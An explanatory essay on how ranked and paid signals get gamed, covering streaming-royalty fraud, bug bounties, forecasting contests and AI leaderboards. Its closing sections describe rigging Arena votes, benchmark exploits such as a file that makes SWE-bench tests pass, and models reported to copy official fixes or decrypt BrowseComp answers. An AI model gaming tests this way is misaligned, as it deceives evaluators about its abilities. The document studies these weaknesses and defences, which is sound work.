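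### Moving just across the boundary

All of these error rates come from data on past behaviour, and people change their behaviour once they learn the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. The "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and each applicant can then change their details at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains an applicant 2. An applicant who would be rejected therefore makes the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, if that cost is less than 2.

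Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants families with more than 100 books, and families value a place at the price of 40 books. If it sets the limit at 100, families with as few as 61 will buy the rest. It should ask for 140, because only families who already have more than 100 will find that worth reaching. The stricter rule picks the right families, but many of them have to buy books they don't need.

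Suppose a music service bans accounts that play more than 200 songs a day. A gamer can set each bot to play exactly 200. At half a cent a play, each account still earns $30 a month, while its place on a family plan costs $2.50. To remove the profit, the service would have to lower the limit to about 17 songs a day, which an ordinary listener passes in an hour. The limit of 200 is still useful, because a gamer who had planned on 636 plays a day per account now needs about three times as many accounts. But no limit on daily plays can separate bots from people on its own.

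Hardt and colleagues advise relying on details that a gamer can't change without losing something. They tested this on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site, half of them spam. A spammer can easily write more words, but deleting the link or phone number defeats the purpose of the message. Their rule accounted for how much a spammer would lose by making each change, and it did better than a standard classifier after even a small amount of gaming. However, the gaming was simulated, and they chose the size of those losses by judgement.

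The best rule may be impractical to compute in general. Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating it is NP-hard for some cost functions, so no known method is fast on every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that small changes can't improve is hard in the worst case. Platforms can manage without the best rule because they only need one that makes gaming unprofitable.

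### Secrecy, delay and silent discounts

Facebook kept CopyCatch's real limits secret so that gamers couldn't adjust their behaviour to stay just within them. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the results, as Smith did when he noticed which songs were taken down. Gamers still lose songs and accounts while they experiment, so secrecy works best when each attempt means a large loss.

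A platform can make those experiments less informative by delaying removals. If it removes a month's worth of fake reviews at once, instead of each one within the hour, the seller has to guess which of many changes led to detection. But the fake reviews mislead shoppers in the meantime, and Amazon's late deletions mostly came after the sellers' campaigns had ended. Delay makes more sense for a royalty pool, where the service can withhold the money while it waits, than for a chart or star rating that people are already using.

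Silent discounting avoids this problem. The platform leaves the signal visible but doesn't count it, so the gamer keeps paying for something worthless. Deezer excludes manipulated plays from royalty payments, which immediately protects other musicians' money, but it's less clear that this discourages anyone. Synthetic uploads to Deezer kept rising under the policy, though many uploaders didn't intend to cheat. A gamer who earned nothing on Deezer could also still profit on other services. Gamers also learn of the discount when they receive their royalty statements.

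In July 2026 Deezer went further and began deleting fully AI-generated tracks that people had tried to profit from with fake plays, along with any that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. The gamer loses the song as well as the plays, but can generate another song for almost nothing.

### People punished by mistake

Musicians can receive fake plays without buying any. A promoter may have bought them without telling the musician, a rival may have sent them to cause trouble, or a bot may have played the song as camouflage. Checks on items can't distinguish these cases from fraud by the musician, and a service that removes the song punishes the musician for someone else's plays. Discounting the fake plays is much fairer, because an innocent musician loses only money that no real listener generated. Group methods also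 help, since they can show that the accounts behind the plays were serving a different customer.

The owners of stolen accounts are in a similar position. When CopyCatch caught an account, Facebook deleted some of its Likes from the past month and stopped it from liking Pages for the next month. In most of the groups that staff checked, the accounts belonged to real people whose browsers or computers had been misused. Deleting the fake Likes was right, but the ban punished the victims of that misuse.

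Software developers can lose more, because a ban from an app store may close their business. OECD's *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that Apple's fraud system flagged legitimate developers and caused them economic harm. The summary is AI-generated and gives no number of cases, so it's weak evidence of how often this happens. Even rare mistakes would matter at Apple's scale. It deactivated 40.4 million customer accounts in 2025, so a 1% error rate would mean about 400,000 accounts were wrongly deactivated.

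Platforms could reduce the harm by matching the penalty to the evidence. A suspicious pattern is enough to stop counting a play, because the platform can easily restore it later. Closing an account or deleting a catalogue calls for evidence about the particular person and a way to appeal to someone who can review the case. Appeals take staff time and give gamers some information about the rules, but without them a platform has little chance of learning how many of its bans were wrong.

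## Changing what is counted, paid and admitted

Detection depends on telling fake signals from real ones. A platform can also change its rules so that cheating no longer benefits the cheater, even if it can't tell who is cheating. Those rules apply to everyone, so honest users bear some of the burden.

### Paying by subscriber

Suppose a music service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and 70% of the money, $7,000, goes to a royalty pool. Real people hold 990 of the accounts and each play 300 songs a month. The other ten accounts are bots that all play the same person's songs, each 19,080 times a month, the rate Michael Smith planned.

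1. People play 297,000 songs and bots play 190,800, for a total of 487,800.
2. Under a pro-rata rule, the bots' owner takes 39% of the pool.
3. Under a user-centric payout, the owner gets back only the $7 that each bot's own fee put in.

| | Pro-rata | User-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the bots' owner | $2,738 | $70 |
| Fees for the ten accounts | $100 | $100 |
| Owner's profit or loss | $2,638 | −$30 |
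| Paid to all other artists | $4,262 | $6,930 |

*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) calls a payout rule fraud-proof if adding fake subscribers never raises a cheat's income by more than the fees those subscribers pay. It proves that user-centric payout meets this standard and that pro-rata payout does not. The same is true when a cheat bribes real subscribers. The band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept. Under a user-centric rule, a fan who did so all month could give the band no more than the artists' share of one subscription.

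This protection makes the value of a play very uneven. Someone who plays one song in a month gives that artist $7, while someone who plays 1,000 gives 0.7 cents a play. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof rule can put a fixed limit on such gaps between artists. They find that taking more of the platform's commission from people who listen little, their proposed compromise, narrows the gaps on real listening data. In the example above, this compromise would return exactly $100 to the bots' owner, who would break even on fees.

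### What a user-centric payout leaves open

All of this assumes that the cheat pays for the subscriptions. A thief who hijacks accounts doesn't, so even $7 an account is profit. Each bot in the example earns $274 under pro-rata, so the thief would need 39 times as many accounts for the same income. But the thief could also use far fewer plays, which would make the fraud harder to notice. If the owner of a stolen account listened to nothing that month, a single play would collect the full $7.

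France's national music centre, the CNM, expected fraud to move in this direction. Its report *Music streaming* (2021) names inactive subscribers and unused places on family plans as likely targets, and some interviewees thought such fraud would be harder to spot. They also agreed that pro-rata suits free accounts, because advertising income rises with listening. A bot on a free account could therefore still earn more by playing more. A payout rule also doesn't protect charts, which still count every play.

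The cost to honest artists seems modest. According to the CNM, artists outside the 10,000 most played would on average gain or lose a few euros a year at most, though rap and hip-hop would lose a noticeable share to rock and pop. Estimates of what switching would require differed widely. Deezer expected it to take about 240 days of staff time, while Spotify expected its operating costs to rise by 2% to 3%.

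### The SoundCloud trial

SoundCloud, a streaming service popular with independent musicians, introduced user-centric payouts in 2021. *Building a fan economy with Fan-Powered Royalties* (Cirisano, Gresham and Thakrar, 2022) compares what 118,000 artists received over 11 months with what they would have received under pro-rata. Artists whose payouts fell by more than 75% averaged 914 plays per listener, compared with 13 for the rest. One artist with 3,873 plays per listener received $24 instead of the $8,400 due under pro-rata.

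SoundCloud commissioned the study, and Cirisano and colleagues inferred the use of bots from the play counts. If the 3,873 plays cover all 11 months, they come to about 12 a day. One devoted fan could play that many, but an entire audience averaging that many is much more suspicious. The artist's page also had some songs with tens of thousands of plays and others with fewer than 100.

The trial shows that the rule takes money from the accounts it is meant to affect. It doesn't show what cheats did next, and the researchers say only that they had not yet seen new methods on the same scale. The share of honest artists who benefit is also uncertain. The study found that 56% of artists earned more, but Music Business Worldwide's *User-centric* reports that a separate Pro Musik study of SoundCloud artists put the figure at 41.5%.

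### Limiting each account's share

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends the pro-rata pool. The argument is that bots can't really play without limit, because the platform removes accounts that play too much. What matters is how many plays a fake account can make without being caught. For an artist with hardly any real plays, cheating doesn't pay if

plays per fake account ÷ average plays per subscriber ≤ cost of the account ÷ its contribution to the pool.

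With a $10 fee and a $7 contribution, the right-hand side is 1.43. If the average subscriber plays 300 songs a month, the platform has to stop each fake account from playing more than about 429 undetected.

Deezer's payout formula counts at most 1,000 plays a month from each subscriber, and the company says the average is 600. If a subscriber goes over the limit, Deezer scales down every play, so each of 2,000 plays counts as half a play, according to Complete Music Update's *Deezer is reworking the way it allocates royalties again* (2025). Deezer (2025) says the limit has also applied to songwriters' royalties in France since January 2025.

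The limit greatly reduces the profit from a bot but may not remove it. A bot at the limit counts for 1.67 times the average subscriber, which is more than the 1.43 needed to recover a $10 fee. At the prices in the example, it would earn about $11.67 for that fee, and the profit would be much larger with a $2.50 place on a family plan. Deezer also gives double weight to songs that listeners search for, and a bot can search for a song as easily as a fan can. The limit also affects honest listeners, because it scales down the plays of a devoted fan who listens to one band all day.

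Yu also suggests mixing the two payout rules. With Deezer's limit and the example's prices, paying about 36% of the money by the user-centric rule and the rest pro rata would be enough to make the $10 bot unprofitable.

Yu's other reassurance is weaker. In the model, fake plays can't grow forever even when detection is poor, because each one reduces the value of the others. But at Smith's rate, with an average of 300 plays and a $10 account, the upper bound is about 145 fake plays for every real one. Yu adds that fraud can make the pool fairer, because the artists who cheat in the model are those with the fewest real plays, and cheating raises their income. But an unpopular musician who refuses to cheat wouldn't benefit.

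### Spotify's minimum

Since April 1, 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. It must also reach a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that cheaters can't aim for it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify’s royalty model, including the 1,000 annual streams royalty policy* (2024).

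The minimum is too low to have stopped Smith, though the rule should hurt anyone who spreads fake plays more thinly. Under his 2017 plan, each of 100,000 songs would have had about 2,400 plays a year, and he had enough accounts to give each song many different listeners. He could have spread the same plays across about 240,000 songs before falling below the minimum. In Yu's model, a low threshold changes nothing, and a slightly higher one makes cheats buy more fake plays to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off.

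Spotify introduced the minimum mainly because small payments often never reached artists, rather than to fight fraud. Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) explains that the affected tracks earned an average of 2 cents a month, which was often lost to distributors' and banks' minimum withdrawals and fees. These tracks account for about 0.5% of plays and around $50 million a year from a pool of over $10 billion. That money now goes to more popular tracks.

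The music site Nialler9 quotes figures from the data company Luminate showing that 88% of 253 million tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays in 2025, and that almost half had ten or fewer. Most of their owners lost pennies. But the minimum applies to each track separately, so a musician with 50 songs and 900 plays of each gets nothing for 45,000 plays, which would be worth about $135 at 0.3 cents a play.

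Spotify changed its rules for noise recordings at the same time. Rain and white noise tracks now have to last at least two minutes to earn a royalty, so someone who had cut a recording into 30-second tracks has to switch to two-minute ones and earns a quarter as much for the same listening time. The change is small, but it is easy to enforce and hard to get around because a track's length is not in dispute.

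### Fines on distributors

Spotify also charges distributors €10 a month for each track with large-scale fake streaming. FUGA, a distributor, passes the charge on to its clients. According to Hypebot's *Spotify to charge $10 per song for fake streams*, the charge applies when more than 90% of a track's plays are fake.

A charge per track falls hardest on people who spread fake plays over a huge catalogue. A song with 2,400 fake plays a year earns about 60 cents a month, so one charge of about $11 cancels 18 months of income. If Spotify flagged more than about one in 18 of these songs each month, the catalogue would lose money, and the old advice to use more songs with fewer plays on each would be wrong.

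The fine threatens established artists much less, because a song with 10,000 real plays could gain up to 90,000 fake ones before passing the 90% mark. Spotify can still remove the fake plays without imposing a fine. Spotify also sends FUGA a monthly list of the tracks it caught, which helps innocent clients investigate but lets guilty ones see which of their tracks escaped detection.

Fines give distributors a reason to stop serving cheats, which they lacked when they only earned commission, but also a reason to drop anyone who looks suspicious. The Fader's *How music distributors, bots, and streaming platforms are stopping legitimate artists* (2024) describes how the distributor DistroKid froze the account of a musician, McCallion, over suspected fake plays. DistroKid has a three-strike system, but McCallion says she never received a strike. Her case doesn't show that the fines caused such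 freezes. The benefit of the fines is also unproven, because Spotify has not published a comparison of fraud before and after it introduced them.

### Fees, identity checks and proof of personhood

Charging for admission makes every fake account more expensive, but it works only if the fee is higher than what the account is expected to earn. Smith's bots could easily earn more than a subscription cost, and a fee high enough to stop them would also have driven away people who wanted to listen to music.

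Identity checks cost less if a platform checks only the people it pays, as music distributors are starting to do. These checks make it harder for someone to come back under a new name after a ban, but they don't prove that the person's audience is real.

Proof of personhood goes further, using a credential to show that an account belongs to a human being who has no other account on the system, ideally without revealing who that person is. A reliable credential would stop one person from opening a thousand accounts. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues one after scanning a person's irises.

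Real people could still cheat with the credential. In 17 of the 22 groups that Facebook staff checked after CopyCatch flagged them, the accounts belonged to real people, and the Amazon sellers' reviewers were real customers. People could rent out their credentials, as some now sell their opinions, or let an AI agent use them. But the credential would make gaming more expensive, because renting a thousand people's credentials costs more than inventing a thousand people. Honest users would have to trust the issuer, and anyone unable or unwilling to enrol would lose access.

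### arXiv's cap

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more thin papers. On October 1 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, calling the cap a stopgap. October's submissions rose to 42,152, then a record, Times Higher Education reported in November.

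The most likely reason is that few people had been submitting more than two papers a month. As an invented example, suppose 30,000 people submit one paper, 3,000 submit two and 500 submit six. They send in 39,000 papers altogether. The cap blocks 2,000 of them, or about 5%, and a slightly larger rise in the number of submitters would make up for that. AI has made it easier for many people to write one more paper, and the cap does nothing about that. (Amazon's cap of three books a day leaves ordinary authors just as free.)

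Co-authors can also take turns submitting, because the cap applies to the person who submits, so five colleagues can post ten papers a month between them. One month is a poor test of the cap, since October has often been busier than September on arXiv and the total might have been even higher without the cap. But October's increase was 4.4%, compared with an average of about 3% a month for a doubling in two years, so the cap didn't stop the growth.

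The cap may still have done what arXiv needed, because a moderator who no longer receives 20 papers from one person has a more manageable job, even if the total rises. But it disadvantages honest researchers who finish several projects at once, and anyone who submits papers on behalf of a large group.

arXiv had already tried a penalty aimed at careless use of AI. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, but only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, CERN Courier (2026) reports. That standard protects honest authors, and anyone can check whether a paper exists. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). An author can also have software check the references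 first, which removes the evidence without improving the research.

### Removing the reward at curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a flood of false reports of security flaws. They responded by removing the reward for reports, much as X responded to spam by banning paid posting.

curl had run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real flaws. The Stack reports that it led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. By the end, AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist were overwhelming the volunteers who had to check them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried several remedies that LWN describes. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat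 better, but not well enough.

curl ended the bounty in January 2026. The project said it had given people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

The bounty already paid only for confirmed flaws, so a false report normally earned nothing. People still sent large numbers of them because sending a report took almost no effort, while checking it took an expert's time. A generated report with even a 1% chance of being right is worth about $11.50 on average to the sender, and someone else has to check the 99 in 100 that are wrong.

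A refundable deposit would deal with this more directly. If reporters had to put down $20 and got it back for a valid report, the sender in this example would lose about $8 per report on average. A researcher who was right one time in three would still expect to make about $370 per report. But a deposit would put off students and people without a suitable bank card, and curl would have had to handle payments and refund disputes.

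When curl closed its bounty, it also moved its security reports from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne to GitHub. The project soon called the move a mistake and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, according to curl (2026). So the reporting system mattered as well as the money. The return doesn't show whether false reports became less common, and people can still send them to try to build a reputation.

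Ending the bounty also ended payments to honest researchers, including those who used AI well. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The streaming service Tidal risks denying honest musicians pay too. It won't pay royalties on music it identifies as wholly AI-generated, as 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* reports, even if people enjoy it.

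### Rankings based on confirmed flaws

XBOW, an AI system that looks for security flaws, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in 2025. HackerOne awards reputation points mainly for reports that the affected company accepts. It deducts points for invalid reports, and praise from fake accounts would not make those reports valid.

XBOW's reports went through three checks. Automated validators tried to confirm each flaw, for example by opening a web page in a browser to see whether the system's injected code ran. XBOW's staff then reviewed the report, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. Finally, the affected company or its representatives assessed it. By its account, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 reports without yet fixing them. They had marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as merely informative, and many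 of the rest were awaiting a decision.

About 41% of the reports had been accepted, which is much stronger evidence of ability than a download count. XBOW did the first part of the checking itself, whereas the curl reporters left all of it to the maintainers. But the number of confirmed flaws is still a proxy for security. A system built to earn points may look for many easy flaws instead of one that would take months to find and could do far more harm.

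### Forecasting contests and honest probabilities

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. Forecasters give probabilities for future events, and Metaculus scores them once the outcomes are known. Votes from other accounts do not affect the result.

Such contests use a proper scoring rule, one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The simplest example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can compare two answers:

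- Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- Saying 100% gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

In general, a forecast that differs from the forecaster's belief by d adds d² to the expected score, so exaggeration always costs something.

A prize for coming first changes this. Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated events, each with a 60% chance, and 99 of them say 60% every time. The last one says 70% every time, which gives a worse expected score but wins outright if seven or more of the events happen, a 38% chance. Had the last forecaster also said 60%, all 100 would have tied and each would have received a hundredth of the prize. With 100 events, the same exaggeration would win only about 13% of the time, but its expected winnings would still be far more than a hundredth of the prize.

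A second account makes the gamble safer. If it forecasts 50% for every event, it wins when five or fewer events happen, which has a 37% chance. Together, the two accounts take first place three times out of four, even though their owner knows no more than anyone else. Real forecasters disagree with each other, which reduces the advantage in practice but doesn't remove the incentive.

Paying others besides the winner doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's positive total score. A guaranteed total of 10 earns 100 shares, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns an average of 200. Payment in direct proportion to the score, with losses for negative scores, would keep forecasters honest, but few people would enter a contest in which they could owe money.

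The AI systems' success in the Cup is good evidence of forecasting ability, because luck is less likely to explain two top places than one. The evidence is weaker if many AI systems entered, since the best of 50 similar entries will have done well partly by luck. A developer can run 50 variants of a forecasting system with little more effort than one, so even a contest with verified outcomes needs a limit on entries per person.

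### Ranking the defences

The ranking below is by strength of evidence, not by how much good each defence might do.

1. **User-centric payout.** A proof and a comparison on real listening data both support it against bots that play all day. How well it works against hijacked accounts is unknown.
2. **Verified outcomes.** HackerOne's checks and resolved forecasts make it very hard to fake the individual signals. Curl's experience shows how expensive the checking can be.
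3. **Removing the reward.** Ending a payment certainly ends the profit from it. Neither X nor curl has shown by how much the spam fell.
4. **Limits on each account's plays.** The arithmetic is sound, but Deezer's limit may be slightly too high, and Deezer has not published its effect on fraud.
5. **Fines on distributors.** They should make thinly spread plays unprofitable if detection is good enough. There are no public results.
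6. **Identity checks and proof of personhood.** They should raise the price of fake accounts, but many gamed signals already come from real people.
7. **Minimum play counts.** Smith's plan would have cleared Spotify's, and Yu's model predicts that a modest minimum either fails or makes matters worse.
8. **Caps on submissions.** arXiv's total rose in the first month. The cap may have spread the work more evenly, but nobody has measured that.

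## Leaderboards that rank AI models

A high place on an AI leaderboard is worth real money to developers, who advertise it when they release a model. Most of these leaderboards rank models by people's votes or automatic tests because, unlike forecasting contests, they have no real-world outcomes to score the models against.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for the first answer, the second answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site picks the two models and shows their names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Visitors can also choose which two models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

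A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a rating R such that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A program finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times and A wins 503. The gap between them is 400 × log₁₀(503 ÷ 497), or about 2 points, and seven more votes for B would reverse their order. With 10,000 battles between the two:

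| Rating gap | Share of battles the leader wins | Extra votes that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | about 60 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 290 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 1,430 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 2,800 |

Actual ratings also depend on how both models did against every other model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes from real Arena data, or three in every 100,000, changed which model came first. Removing the same number at random would hardly ever do this, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were too close to separate. Rankings from MT-bench, where experts judge answers to carefully written prompts, were much more stable.

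### Rigging the votes

Arena hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that the answers can reveal which model wrote them. Models use different words, and a simple program that counted words could identify a particular model's answers with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested, given a suitable prompt. Asking a model to identify itself also worked well, but Arena already discarded votes on answers that mentioned a model's name.

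The researchers then added biased votes to a copy of Arena's records of about 1.7 million real votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 biased votes. They write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000, but this was true of only six of the eight one-place moves they simulated within the top five. Pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125, probably in part because it already had 77,509 votes.

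Someone promoting one model also has to wait for it to appear. Each battle uses two of the 129 models, so a given model appears about once in 65 prompts, and those 3,127 votes required 206,000 prompts.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's rating by voting on battles between other models. If the favoured model has often lost to model C, extra wins for C make those losses count less against it, and its rating rises. In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four places when the attacker voted only on battles that included it. These models started at around 92nd place, so the result is weak evidence of how easily someone could take first place.

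The first study estimated that an attack would cost $440 if there were no defences, nearly all of it for training the program that recognises the model. Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when the study appeared. The researchers also suggested giving repeated prompts little or no weight. They estimated that each new prompt would cost an attacker $2.20, so the 206,000 prompts would cost about $450,000. Discounting repeated prompts would do less to stop a model's own developer, who could recognise its answers by hiding a watermark in them or keeping a log of them.

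Checking each voter's choices against everyone else's is less reliable, because an attacker can look like an ordinary visitor by following the public ranking when voting on models that don't matter to the attack. Publishing slightly wrong ratings can make anyone who copies them stand out, but adding enough noise to catch more attackers also scrambles the ranking for honest readers. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went strongly against the models' past results. Even the strictest version let their attack raise the target model six or seven places, and such a filter also discards honest votes for a model that was expected to lose.

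In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, though it could have missed some.

### Choosing the best of 27

A developer can also raise its rank without false votes by entering several versions of a model under code names before a release, checking their scores and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles and other Arena records. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

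The Llama 4 model that Arena ranked also differed from the one Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called the ranked model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Against evenly matched opponents, luck gives a rating a standard error of about 347 ÷ √n points after n votes, which is 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000. On average, the luckiest of several identical copies will beat its true rating by:

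| Identical copies tested | With 3,000 votes each | With 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 25 points |

This is regressional Goodhart, except that the developer chooses how many attempts to make. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter compares it to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result.

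Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that margin.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Its own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena's figure is a much more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone.

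But real versions are not identical. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that the simulation mixes luck with true differences between versions. If the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 3,000 votes, the highest score will be about 42 points above the average true rating. About 38 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and only 4 are luck.

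Arena sees the 38 points as a good thing, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's other users. But it is still unfair to a developer who enters only one version and has to guess which one voters will like. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer had more tries. Arena replied that anyone could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that large companies tested more because they made more models.

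The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If luck in its first 3,000 votes puts a model 14 points too high when it enters the ranking, only about 1.4 of those points remain after 27,000 more votes. By then, the developer will probably have announced the model's initial rank.

### Learning what Arena's voters ask

Frequent testing also gives developers more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all battle data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Old prompts help developers prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

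To test how much this data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a small model. The version trained on no Arena examples won 23.5% of its comparisons with a Llama model, while the version whose training examples were 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, which the researchers took as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. Arena objected that the comparisons used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of its human voters. MMLU is a poor test of whether the model improved at anything else, because training on chat answers is unlikely to teach a model many new facts. The experiment shows that Arena's data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the data would raise a model's rank on the site.

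### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, addresses some of these problems. If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten versions at once. If a model that entered the ranking early differs from the one the developer later releases, Arena removes it until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the score.

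Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while only 47 were officially listed as retired. A retired model keeps its old results even as visitors' requests change. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

Developers can still test several private versions and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time. The rules also allow Arena to list a model after 1,000 votes, although it typically collects more. Its 2025 technical note cited a minimum of 3,000. Scores based on fewer votes depend more on luck, so the preliminary label matters more than before.

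### Passing a test without doing the task

Automatic benchmarks use a program instead of voters to score models. In an agent benchmark, the program checks whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent can therefore raise its score by interfering with the program.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system built to search for such weaknesses. It uses a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, list its flaws and write an exploit that scores as highly as possible without attempting the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, ran BenchJack on ten well-known benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine and found 219 flaws in all.

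An agent could make every test in SWE-bench Verified report a pass by adding a nine-line file. The benchmark, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, runs a project's tests in the same environment where it has installed the agent's changes. It first restores the official test files, but it leaves other files, including the added one, unchanged.

These results show that the benchmarks were insecure, not that published scores were false. BenchJack was looking for exploits, whereas a model taking the test may just fix the bug. But Wang and colleagues also give an example of a published score that was inflated. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fix in the project's history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

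Repairs worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch each flaw, then ran BenchJack again. Nearly all the old exploits stopped working, but the share of tasks BenchJack could cheat on fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds on those four, the share was below 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop work, although there may be exploits that BenchJack did not find. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after patching. The researchers attribute this to designs that let the agent reach the grading system, which would take a redesign to fix.

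One of their eight types of flaw is an answer that the agent can reach during the test. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and had decrypted the answers. Encryption keeps people and search engines from coming across the answers by accident, but it gives little protection against an agent that can find the key and write code. A test of web research has to allow web access, so it is safer to keep the answers offline.

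### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also stop being useful without anyone attacking it. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Training on the original solutions raises a model's score and overly strict tests lower it, but the two faults don't cancel out. Suppose 10% of the tasks reject any solution that differs from the original programmer's in some detail the task never mentioned. A model that solves every task correctly will score about 90%, so one that scores 95% was probably trained on some of the original solutions. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score may therefore reflect memorized solutions rather than better programming.

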